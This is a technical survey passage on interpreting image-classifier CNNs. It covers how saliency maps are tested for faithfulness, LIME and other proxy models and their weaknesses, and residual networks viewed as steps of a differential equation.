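| SmoothGrad | The same, averaged over noisy copies | Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per copy | Single pixels |
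| Integrated gradients | How does the change in score since the baseline divide among pixels? | Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | Single pixels |
| LRP | How does the score divide among pixels? | All layers | 1 forward, 1 backward | Single pixels |
| CAM | How does the logit divide among positions in the last layer? | Last feature maps and a linear head after global average pooling | 1 forward | The layer's grid, such as 7 × 7 |
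| Grad-CAM | Which positions support the class? | Feature maps and their gradients | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | The chosen layer's grid |
| Occlusion | How would covering this region affect the score? | Outputs only | 1 forward per patch position, often hundreds | Depends on patch size and step |
| Shapley values | How does the score divide among regions, over all combinations? | Outputs only | $2^d$ forward for *d* regions, fewer with sampling | The chosen regions |

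## Do saliency maps describe the network?

Researchers cannot tell whether a saliency map is faithful to the network by looking at it, so they test it indirectly. They damage the network and check whether the map changes, remove the marked pixels and check whether the prediction changes, or set up a case where they already know which pixels matter.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from the minimal requirement that a map describing what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. They replaced the weights of an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet with random numbers in 17 steps, from the logits down to the first layer. After each step, they recomputed the map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map.

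Randomizing the network's weights changed plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps. It hardly changed guided backpropagation maps or Guided Grad-CAM maps, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images because it has learned no connection between images and labels. For a handwritten zero, the network's guided backpropagation map still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

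After randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. The same happens in the two-map "bird" network, where gradient times input gives the two active cells scores of 2 and −0.5. If random weights of −3 and 1 replace those of the head, the scores become −3 and 0.5. Both signs flip, but the same two cells stand out because an empty cell scores zero whatever the weights are. A viewer who sees only the brightness of the map would miss the change in sign.

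Adebayo and colleagues also found that the output of an edge detector, which involves no network, closely resembles some saliency maps. They traced the resemblance to convolution, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. In that network, a pixel's gradient depends on which of the surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant and only edges stand out. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that edges attract human attention, so a map of edges looks convincing whether or not it reflects the network.

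### Criticism of the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images biased the result of the sanity checks. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the maps of a trained network and a random one may both mark it. In that case, the similarity of the maps would not be evidence for or against the method.

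To avoid this, they made pictures that contain a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from that of a random network. They got similar results with pairs of ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but there are too few of them, all judged by eye, to establish how often it does.

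In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. On three CNNs, they replaced the highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how fast the class's probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although they had done worse on that test.

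One of their two explanations is that noisy maps score well on the test. The test typically measures the structural similarity of two maps, which depends on how the scores in corresponding patches vary together. Two maps of independent random noise do not vary together, so a method that returned new noise every time would score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

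Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lawn, no weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lawn blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations tend to stay influential. If one activation is five times as large as another and both receive random weights from the same zero-centred normal distribution, the smaller one contributes more only about 13% of the time. In a ResNet, randomisation doesn't affect the connections that carry a block's input past its layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should barely have changed.

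Binder and several of these colleagues helped develop LRP, one of the methods that rank low in the test, but their argument does not depend on LRP. It explains why a good map may keep some of its structure after randomisation, but it is a weaker defence of a map that stays the same after every layer has been randomised. They accept that a map should respond to randomisation, and recommend treating the result as a yes-or-no check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested with an unmodified backward pass passes that check.

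### Deleting and inserting pixels

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores that have become standard. For the deletion score, one sets pixels to zero from most to least important, plots the class's probability against the fraction removed, and takes the area under the curve. A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion score starts from a blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

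In the two-map network, the probability of "bird" starts at 0.82. Removing the top left quarter of the photograph reduces it to 0.38, and then removing the bottom right quarter as well raises it to 0.5. A map that ranks the top left quarter first and the bottom right quarter last has a deletion score of about 0.45. The reverse ranking scores about 0.83, because the probability rises to 0.88 before it falls.

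RISE is also a method for making maps. It covers the image with thousands of random masks, records the class's probability for each, and averages the masks, weighting each by its probability. Petsiuk and colleagues compared it with other methods on ResNet-50 and ImageNet.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |
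| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did best on both scores, though it needed 8,000 passes per image and its procedure closely resembles the test. Grad-CAM and LIME scored almost the same on deletion but not on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion favours sharp maps, while insertion favours spread-out ones, which add useful secondary detail early on.

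Both scores depend on the network's response to damaged images. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the network may classify an oval region pasted onto a plain background as a balloon, so they use a blurred background for insertion. They keep a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this problem is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the mean colour, and the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and accuracy fell mainly because the first network had not been trained on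 such images.

Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), retrains the network so that it can adapt to the removed pixels. For each saliency method, they computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour, and trained five new networks on the result. Accuracy should fall faster for better methods as more pixels are replaced. They tested 18 variants of saliency methods on ImageNet and on datasets of birds and food, with a random ranking and an edge filter as controls.

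Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on every dataset. SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the improvement, but noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects while the others remove scattered pixels.

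ROAR has its own weakness because it tests new networks rather than the one the map is supposed to explain. Suppose the original network recognises birds by the branch, and a faithful map marks the branch. After ROAR removes the branches, a new network trained on the altered images can learn to use beaks instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide a good ranking until every copy of that information is removed.

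Smoothness also affects the result. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. For integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone, whereas Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The paper's own method came slightly behind Grad-CAM, but smoothing its maps closed the gap. A retrained network can probably reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a large missing patch.

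Filling the removed pixels with one fixed colour also causes problems, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several studies that criticise the practice. A uniform patch has a visible outline, so if a map marks exactly the bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognise.

### Tests with a known answer

The pointing game, an older test, checks whether a saliency map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a network may recognise a car by the road, in which case the test penalises a map that correctly highlights the road.

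The grid pointing game makes it easier to say where the evidence should be. One joins several photographs of different classes into a grid, usually choosing photographs that the network classifies confidently, and computes a map for one of the classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell}} \max(A_p, 0)}{\sum_{p} \max(A_p, 0)},$$

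where $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel *p*. In a 3 × 3 grid, a uniform map scores 1/9, or about 11%. The game still assumes that the evidence for a class comes only from its own photograph. A lake in another cell might genuinely raise the logit for "duck", and the network has never seen such grids in training.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Researchers can redraw a bird without its beak, leaving no grey square in its place, and measure how much the logit falls. They can then check whether a saliency map ranks the parts in the same order as these measured effects. This solves much of the problem with damaged images, but a method that works on cartoon birds might not work as well on photographs.

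### Grad-CAM and a region the network cannot use

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, also tests Grad-CAM and related methods on a network built so that it cannot use part of the image. Any score a saliency map gives to that part must be wrong.

Grad-CAM can highlight cells that don't affect the logit because it averages the gradients over each feature map. For example, suppose a 2×2 feature map has a 4 in the top left cell and a 2 in the bottom right, and the head multiplies the top two cells by 0.5 and the bottom two by 0, so the bottom row cannot affect the logit. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to 0.25 and multiplies every cell by that average, which gives the bottom right cell a score of 0.5. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and correctly gives the bottom right cell a score of 0.

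Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this is to be expected in a simple untrained network. The network has one convolutional layer with *V* filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer whose weights for the lower half of the maps are zero. The filters and the remaining weights are random, with mean zero and variance τ². If *V* is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at position (*i*, *j*) satisfies

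$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \ge \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \, \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m \rVert_2,$$

where *m* is the image patch beneath that position, and the feature maps measure *h* × *w* before pooling and *h′* × *w′* after it. The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that the network cannot use.

The theorem covers only untrained networks, so they also trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet with a block of weights fixed at zero. This network could not use the bottom 54 rows of pixels, about 24% of the image, but still put the right label among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the unrestricted version. They gave it images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the unusable part, and measured how much of each saliency map lay in the unusable part, as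 a ratio of norms. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on one dataset and 21.6% on another, and Score-CAM averaged 19.9% and 18.5%. A variant called EigenCAM exceeded 50% on both, while HiResCAM scored exactly 0.

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, so a method can pass that test and still produce unfaithful maps. But this error occurs only when the network's head treats positions differently, as VGG-16's dense layers do. In ResNet-50, global average pooling gives every cell of a final feature map the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information.

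### What the scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies to whole families of methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The scores satisfy the completeness axiom and are linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.
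- The possible models include functions flexible enough to change direction near the input, as neural networks can.
- The user wants to infer how the model behaves near that input, for example whether increasing a feature would raise the output.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

The difficulty arises even for functions with one input. Let *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both functions. Yet at *x* = 1 the slope of *f* is 1 and the slope of *g* is −1. Increasing *x* slightly would raise *f* and lower *g*, so a user cannot determine from the score whether the output would rise or fall.

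This worst-case result does not show how often trained CNNs behave like *g*. It also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and would give the correct answer to this question. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that for such questions, running the model on several altered inputs can work better than an elaborate attribution method.

### Rankings that change with the network and the metric

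Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, examined whether explanations improve as networks do. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny on each of three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They saved ten versions of each network during training, 90 in all, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%, and evaluated Grad-CAM and the concept method CRAFT on every version.

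Göller and colleagues found no consistent relationship between accuracy and explanation quality across all the metrics. One faithfulness metric, the correlation between importance scores and changes in the prediction, showed no clear trend with accuracy for either CRAFT or Grad-CAM. On two other faithfulness metrics, including a version of ROAR that removes concepts, CRAFT's explanations improved with accuracy for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny but not for VGG-16. On a randomisation metric, CRAFT got worse as the same two networks became more accurate. Grad-CAM's randomisation scores were all zero or very small, and Göller and colleagues concluded that these metrics do not suit the method. Because the two metrics that showed gains in faithfulness were applied only to CRAFT, those gains are not evidence about saliency maps in general.

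In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested the heatmaps that engineers use to check defect classifiers. Their main dataset contains about 173,000 labelled maps of semiconductor wafers. They used Grad-CAM for two CNNs and for Swin-Tiny, a transformer with CNN-like feature maps. For ViT-Tiny, a standard vision transformer, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. The table gives deletion scores (lower is better).

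| Network and method | Pixels set to zero | Pixels blurred | RISE on the same network, pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

Attention rollout looks more than twice as good as Grad-CAM on either CNN when pixels are set to zero, but worse than Grad-CAM on both when they are blurred. Jia and colleagues defend zero as the natural choice for wafers because it is the background value, and because blurring may leave traces of a defect. That is reasonable, but most photographs have no such natural value.

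RISE did much better than the other methods on all four networks, which suggests that the poor scores came from the explanation methods, not the networks. On photographs of manufactured objects, though, the order reversed for the CNNs. RISE, which had served as the reference on the first dataset, did worse than Grad-CAM, scoring 0.886 against 0.413 on the ResNet and 0.938 against 0.671 on DenseNet-121. Jia and colleagues trained each network only once on this second dataset and call the comparison exploratory.

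### Unreliable does not mean useless

Some of these failures are beyond dispute. Grad-CAM can highlight pixels that cannot affect the output, and an image of edges can be mistaken for an explanation. Claims about which method is best are much weaker. Guided backpropagation fails Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, passes Yona and Greenfeld's, beats plain gradients when Binder and colleagues blur the marked patches, and does worse than random guessing under ROAR. Each test measures something slightly different, so a method's average rank across them would mean little.

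These results don't show that saliency maps in general are useless. HiResCAM avoids the error that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in Grad-CAM, and the maps in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) pass both ROAR and the randomisation test. Leavitt and Morcos use saliency as a cautionary example of research that relied too much on intuition, but they also credit the field with real progress towards more robust methods.

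They recommend using intuition as a source of hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. For example, if a map highlights a bird's beak, covering the beak should lower the logit more than covering other regions of the same size, regardless of what replaces the covered pixels. Checking this takes a few dozen passes through the network. If the prediction fails, the map was misleading for that photograph, even if the method scores well on a benchmark.

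## Proxy models: imitating the network with something simpler

Researchers fit a proxy model, such as a weighted sum or a decision tree, to a network's outputs and interpret it in place of the network. A local proxy imitates the network only near one input, while a global proxy has to imitate it on all inputs. Fan and colleagues identify the extra work of building the proxy as the weakness of these methods. A more serious weakness is that the proxy copies only the network's outputs, so it can compute the same answers in a different way.

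### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known local proxy, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default procedure for images:

1. A segmentation algorithm cuts the photograph into regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, typically 60 to 100 of them.
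2. LIME makes 1,000 altered copies. In each copy it hides every region with probability one half, painting it over with its own mean colour.
3. The network classifies each copy, and LIME records the probability of the class in question.
4. LIME fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which regions are visible. Copies closer to the original count for more.
5. The user sees the regions with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

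If $z_{ij}$ is 1 when region *j* is visible in copy *i* and 0 when it is hidden, and $y_i$ is the network's output, step 4 finds the coefficients β that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|^2, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\!\left(\frac{-d_i^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The penalty λ keeps the coefficients small and has little effect with 1,000 copies. The distance $d_i$ rises from 0 when no regions are hidden to nearly 1 when almost all are. The width ν sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. At the default width of 0.25, a copy with half its regions hidden has a distance of about 0.29 and a weight of about 0.5.

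In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every training photograph of a wolf had snow in the background and none of the husky photographs did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After they saw the LIME explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, although being asked twice may have made some students more suspicious.

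LIME can reveal a model's reliance on snow because snow occupies regions of the image. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of visible and hidden regions can explain why. They also warn that a linear proxy may not be faithful if the network is strongly non-linear even for images close to the photograph.

### Two regions that count only together

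A network with two regions is enough to show what a linear proxy loses. Suppose the network outputs 1 for "bird" only if the head and the wing are both visible, and 0 otherwise. There are four possible masks. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is

$$-0.25 + 0.5 \times \text{head} + 0.5 \times \text{wing}.$$

The table compares this network with another that needs only one of the two regions.

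| Visible | Output if both are needed | Linear fit | Output if either is enough | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Head | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wing | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

For the network that needs both regions, the proxy predicts 0.75 for the full image and explains two thirds of the variance in the outputs. Its coefficients suggest that each region contributes half of the evidence, although hiding either one removes all of it. The proxy for the other network has the same coefficients of 0.5 and differs only in its constant. LIME displays the coefficients but not the constant, so its explanations of the two networks would look identical. Shapley values don't distinguish the two networks either.

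The problem grows with the number of regions a detector requires. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that when the width ν is large and a detector requires *p* regions at once, each region's coefficient is about $1/2^{p-1}$. Experiments on handwritten digits with the default width gave nearly the same values. If a network requires five regions, each has a coefficient of about 0.06, even though hiding any one of them in the original photograph changes the output from 1 to 0. The coefficient is small because a random mask leaves the other four regions visible only one time in sixteen, and the fifth affects the output only in those cases.

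A narrower neighbourhood would help in principle. In the two-region image, LIME's default weights give almost no weight to the mask that hides everything. The coefficients then become roughly 1 and 1 if the network needs both regions, and 0 and 0 if either is enough. These values correctly describe the effect of hiding one region. But with dozens of regions, nearly every random mask hides about half of them, so LIME hardly ever tests a small change.

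*LIMEtree* (2020) replaces the linear model with a regression tree, which could reproduce the table exactly by splitting first on the head and then on the wing. However, a tree that captures every combination of *d* regions may need $2^d$ leaves.

### What the network sees in place of a hidden region

For a linear function of the pixels, Garreau and Mardaoui showed that LIME's coefficient for a region is the sum, over the region's pixels, of each pixel's weight times its difference from the fill colour. By default, LIME fills a region with its mean colour, so a region of one uniform colour scores zero. The fill colour plays a role similar to the baseline in integrated gradients, and the regions the two methods select overlap. On InceptionV3, they compared LIME's top five regions with the top five by summed integrated gradients. The number of regions in both lists, divided by the number in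 at least one, averaged 0.35, against about 0.05 for a random choice. For a very simple network, it was 0.99.

The altered copies also look unlike ordinary photographs. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) examined 100,000 of them and found that the network's top labels were heavily skewed towards a few classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". A proxy fitted to such copies describes the network's behaviour on images with greyed-out patches at least as much as its behaviour on photographs.

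In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME on a photograph of a plaster that InceptionV3 had labelled "band-aid", trying eight simple colours to fill the removed regions. LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important region with any of them. Their own version, LILI, which fills each gap with plausible scenery from a generative model, did. Because the generative model could rebuild an object from a few pixels left at the edge of a gap, they widened each gap slightly.

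On 100 ImageNet photographs, LILI did better than LIME on a metric that measures whether the network still recognises the class after the image is cropped to its highest-scoring regions. LILI's mean score was −1.82 and LIME's was −1.63 (lower is better), a small difference compared with the spread between images. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation and LIME about 4.

### Rules instead of weights

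The two-region example needs a rule such as "if the head and the wing are both visible, the answer is bird". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed a method that produces such rules. They were worried that readers apply a linear explanation where it does not hold. For instance, LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight in a review that calls a film "not bad", and a reader might expect "not" to have a positive weight in "not good" too.

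An anchor is a set of conditions *A* under which the prediction almost never changes. Formally, if *z* is an altered copy of the input *x* that satisfies *A*, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(z) = f(x)}\big] \ge \tau,$$

where *D* is the procedure that makes the copies and τ is usually 0.95. The left-hand side is the rule's precision. Its coverage is the share of all altered copies that satisfy the conditions, and among valid anchors the method prefers those with high coverage.

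The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. If the network needs both regions, the empty rule has a precision of 0.25, "head visible" has 0.5, and "head and wing visible" has 1 and covers a quarter of the copies. If either region is enough, "head visible" already has a precision of 1 and covers half of the copies. So anchors distinguish the two networks, whereas LIME's coefficients do not. A real image has too many masks to try them all, so the algorithm estimates precision from samples and concentrates its queries on the leading candidate rules.

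For images, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the anchor's regions and replace the rest with a different picture. An anchor for "beagle" consisted of several parts of the dog. The network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence for composites that showed the dog under water or with a human body, so the prediction evidently doesn't require a beagle's legs to be visible.

Anchors suit text better than images. The rule "contains 'not' and 'bad'" can be checked against any review, whereas "this region is visible" refers to a patch of one photograph and cannot be applied to others. Coverage is well defined for altered copies of the beagle picture, but users cannot infer from it which other pictures of beagles the network would recognise.

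### Copying the whole network

Rule extraction seeks to describe the network's behavior for every input. The simplest method is to label a large set of inputs with the network's answers and fit a decision tree or a list of if-then rules to them. Craven and Shavlik built such trees in 1996. Ribeiro and colleagues object that a simple model can't fully capture a complex one and that users can't tell where it fails. They add that almost no rule system suits images, because images have too many input features. A rule about the brightness of a single pixel is easy to read but doesn't explain the network's answer in terms a person can understand.

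Finding the tree also takes a lot of computation. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than the best methods for learning trees from data or from queries. It does this by using the network's internal structure as well as its outputs.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, avoided rules about single pixels. Each branching point of their tree has a filter as large as the image, and the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

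$$p_i(x) = \sigma(x \cdot w_i + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the filter, $b_i$ a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The explanation of a prediction is the list of filters along the most probable path. One filter near the bottom of a tree for handwritten digits separates 3 from 8 by looking for ink in the two places where the open ends of a 3 would have to close.

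Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's probabilities, which carry more information than the labels alone. These are the accuracies on handwritten digits for trees eight levels deep:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Soft tree trained on the true labels | 94.45% |
| Soft tree distilled from the network | 96.76% |
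| Convolutional network | 99.21% |

Distillation closed about half the accuracy gap between the tree and the network, but the tree still made four times as many mistakes. On a dataset of letters described by numerical attributes, distillation raised the tree's accuracy only from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the group of networks it was distilled from reached 95.9%. Frosst and Hinton intend people to use the tree in place of the network, accepting the lower accuracy. They write that the tree "works in a completely different way", and do not present it as an explanation of the network.

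Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, built a tree from the network's own filters so that it would describe the network. They first retrained the CNN so that each filter in its last convolutional layer responds to one part of an object, such as a head. For each training image of a category, they then approximated the logit by a weighted sum of the filters' average activations, with weights taken from the gradients. These sums are the leaves of the tree. The algorithm repeatedly merges similar sums into a shared one that uses fewer filters, until a few "decision modes" remain near the top, about five per category for VGG-16. People then name the part that each filter detects, which might show that a mode relies mainly on heads, for example, or on wings.

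### What fidelity leaves open

Fidelity is the usual measure of a proxy's quality. For labels, one counts how often the proxy and the network agree. For scores, one averages the difference between them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g(x_i), f(x_i)\big),$$

where *g* is the proxy, *f* the network and ℓ a loss such as the squared difference. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which condenses many local proxies into a small set that covers the whole network, uses this formula and points out the oddity that lower "fidelity" is then better. The result also depends on the inputs. A LIME proxy can match the network on masked copies and fail on ordinary photographs.

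High average fidelity can hide a proxy's failures in the cases that matter most. Frosst and Hinton's network classified 99.21% of images correctly. A proxy that always gave the true label would therefore agree with the network on 99.21% of images but reproduce none of its mistakes, so it could not help explain why the network misreads certain digits. A fairer test would measure fidelity separately on the images that the network gets wrong.

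A proxy can also match a network's outputs without computing them from the same features, as happened with the trees of Zhang, Yang and colleagues. In tests on 30 animal categories, VGG-16 was 96.7% accurate and the top decision modes 94.4%. The modes' scores differed from the network's by an average of only 5.2% of the largest score. Yet the overlap between the filter contributions in the modes and those in the network was just 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of this gap is deliberate, because the modes leave out minor filters. Agreement was much better for named parts. For birds, the error in a part's contribution averaged 1.3% of the score. The tree may therefore be a fair guide to whether a part such as the head matters, but a poor guide to which filters matter.

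Recent studies of other kinds of network have reached similar conclusions. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict numbers and found that proxies with high fidelity could still miss what made the network more accurate than a simple model. Several of these proxies predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested whether open language models can stand in for closed ones. It found that neither agreement in predictions nor agreement in internal mechanisms implies agreement about which parts of the input matter.

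*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) draws on the philosophy of science to treat a proxy as a theory that must fit every observation of the network made so far, without claiming that it reveals the network's true reasoning. This is stricter than usual practice, which tolerates some error, but it doesn't guarantee that the proxy will match the network on the next input. Researchers have also deliberately built models whose proxy explanations mislead people.

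### Explanations that change between runs

LIME chooses its masks at random, so two runs on the same photograph can highlight different regions. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows an example in which two runs, each with 16,384 masked copies, had an overlap below 0.4, where 1 means identical. The proxy also explained almost none of the variance in the network's output.

They trace the instability to the weights. In their version of LIME, the squared distance is the number of hidden regions, $k$, and a copy's weight is $e^{-k/0.0625}$. With 20 regions, a copy that hides half of them has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and one that hides a single region has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. Only about 2 in 100,000 random masks hide one region or none. Almost all the copies therefore have negligible weight, so the penalty λ dominates the fit and pushes all the coefficients towards zero, which makes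 their order random.

Lindl and colleagues found LIME much more stable. They explained each of 100 photographs ten times, and the rankings of the top ten regions had an average agreement of 0.889, where 1 is perfect. The studies used different measures, but the distance formula probably explains much of the difference. Under the default that Garreau and Mardaoui describe, a copy with half its regions hidden has a weight of 0.5 instead of $10^{-70}$. LILI was slightly less stable than LIME, at 0.852, perhaps because the way it fills a hidden region depends on which others are hidden.

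The obvious remedy is to use more copies. *S-LIME* (2021) applies a statistical test to decide how many an explanation needs. Garreau and Mardaoui proved a bound on this number, but it offers little help because it grows with the seventh power of the number of regions and contains a factor of $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $10^{28}$ at the default width. In practice, LIME clearly stabilizes with far fewer copies.

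Tan and colleagues instead build the weights into the sampling, so that LIME draws mostly copies close to the original and counts them equally. This converges to the same explanation with far fewer copies, but it does not help when the width is too small. At a width of 0.25, their formula would hide any given region about once in nine million draws, so nearly every copy would be identical to the original photograph. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had already shown in *Explaining the Explainer* that, for simple functions, poor settings can make LIME miss important features.

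Other variants replace the random copies with real training examples, add prior knowledge to the regression, or search for a width that balances stability against fidelity. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) catalogue nearly 50 variants and find no agreed way to evaluate them. Half of the variants have no public code, and many papers compare their method only with the original LIME.

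Papers define stability differently. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) fixes the division into regions, repeats LIME with new masks and averages the rank correlation between every pair of runs. *ExplainReduce* instead measures how badly a local proxy fits neighbouring inputs. Neither measure would detect the fault in the two-region example, where the fit uses all four masks and gives the same coefficients every time but does not show that the network needs both regions.

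## Theoretical analysis: explaining networks with mathematics and physics

A proxy model imitates one trained network, whereas a theory usually describes a whole class of networks or the process that trains them. Fan and colleagues classify theory as post-hoc because it explains architectures that already exist. However, some theorems describe networks that haven't been trained yet.

Theorists ask which functions a network can represent, why training finds good weights, and why the trained network works on new images. Fan and colleagues consider such work essential to interpretability, but warn that researchers sometimes make unrealistic assumptions to obtain a proof. Some conclusions also contradict experience. For example, certain bounds on a network's error on new images get worse as the training set grows.

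### Residual blocks as small steps

Each block of a ResNet adds its output to its input. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Finite Layer Neural Networks*, relate this to ordinary differential equations (ODEs), an idea they credit to E (2017). An equation of the form $du/dt = f(u)$ gives the rate at which $u$ changes at every moment. Euler's method solves it approximately by taking short steps of length Δt:

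$$u_{n+1} = u_n + \Delta t\, f(u_n).$$

This is a residual block, with the step length as part of the block's output.

Suppose a feature starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own value. After one unit of time, its exact value is *e*, or about 2.72. Euler's method gives 2 with one step, 2.59 with ten and 2.70 with a hundred. If we treat each residual block as one Euler step, a deeper ResNet follows the same continuous path in finer steps.

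The comparison may explain why removing one residual block from a trained ResNet often does little harm. In the example, leaving out one of the hundred steps changes the result only from 2.70 to 2.68. Removing a layer that shrinks the feature maps often lowers accuracy, but the argument doesn't cover these layers because they are not steps of the equation.

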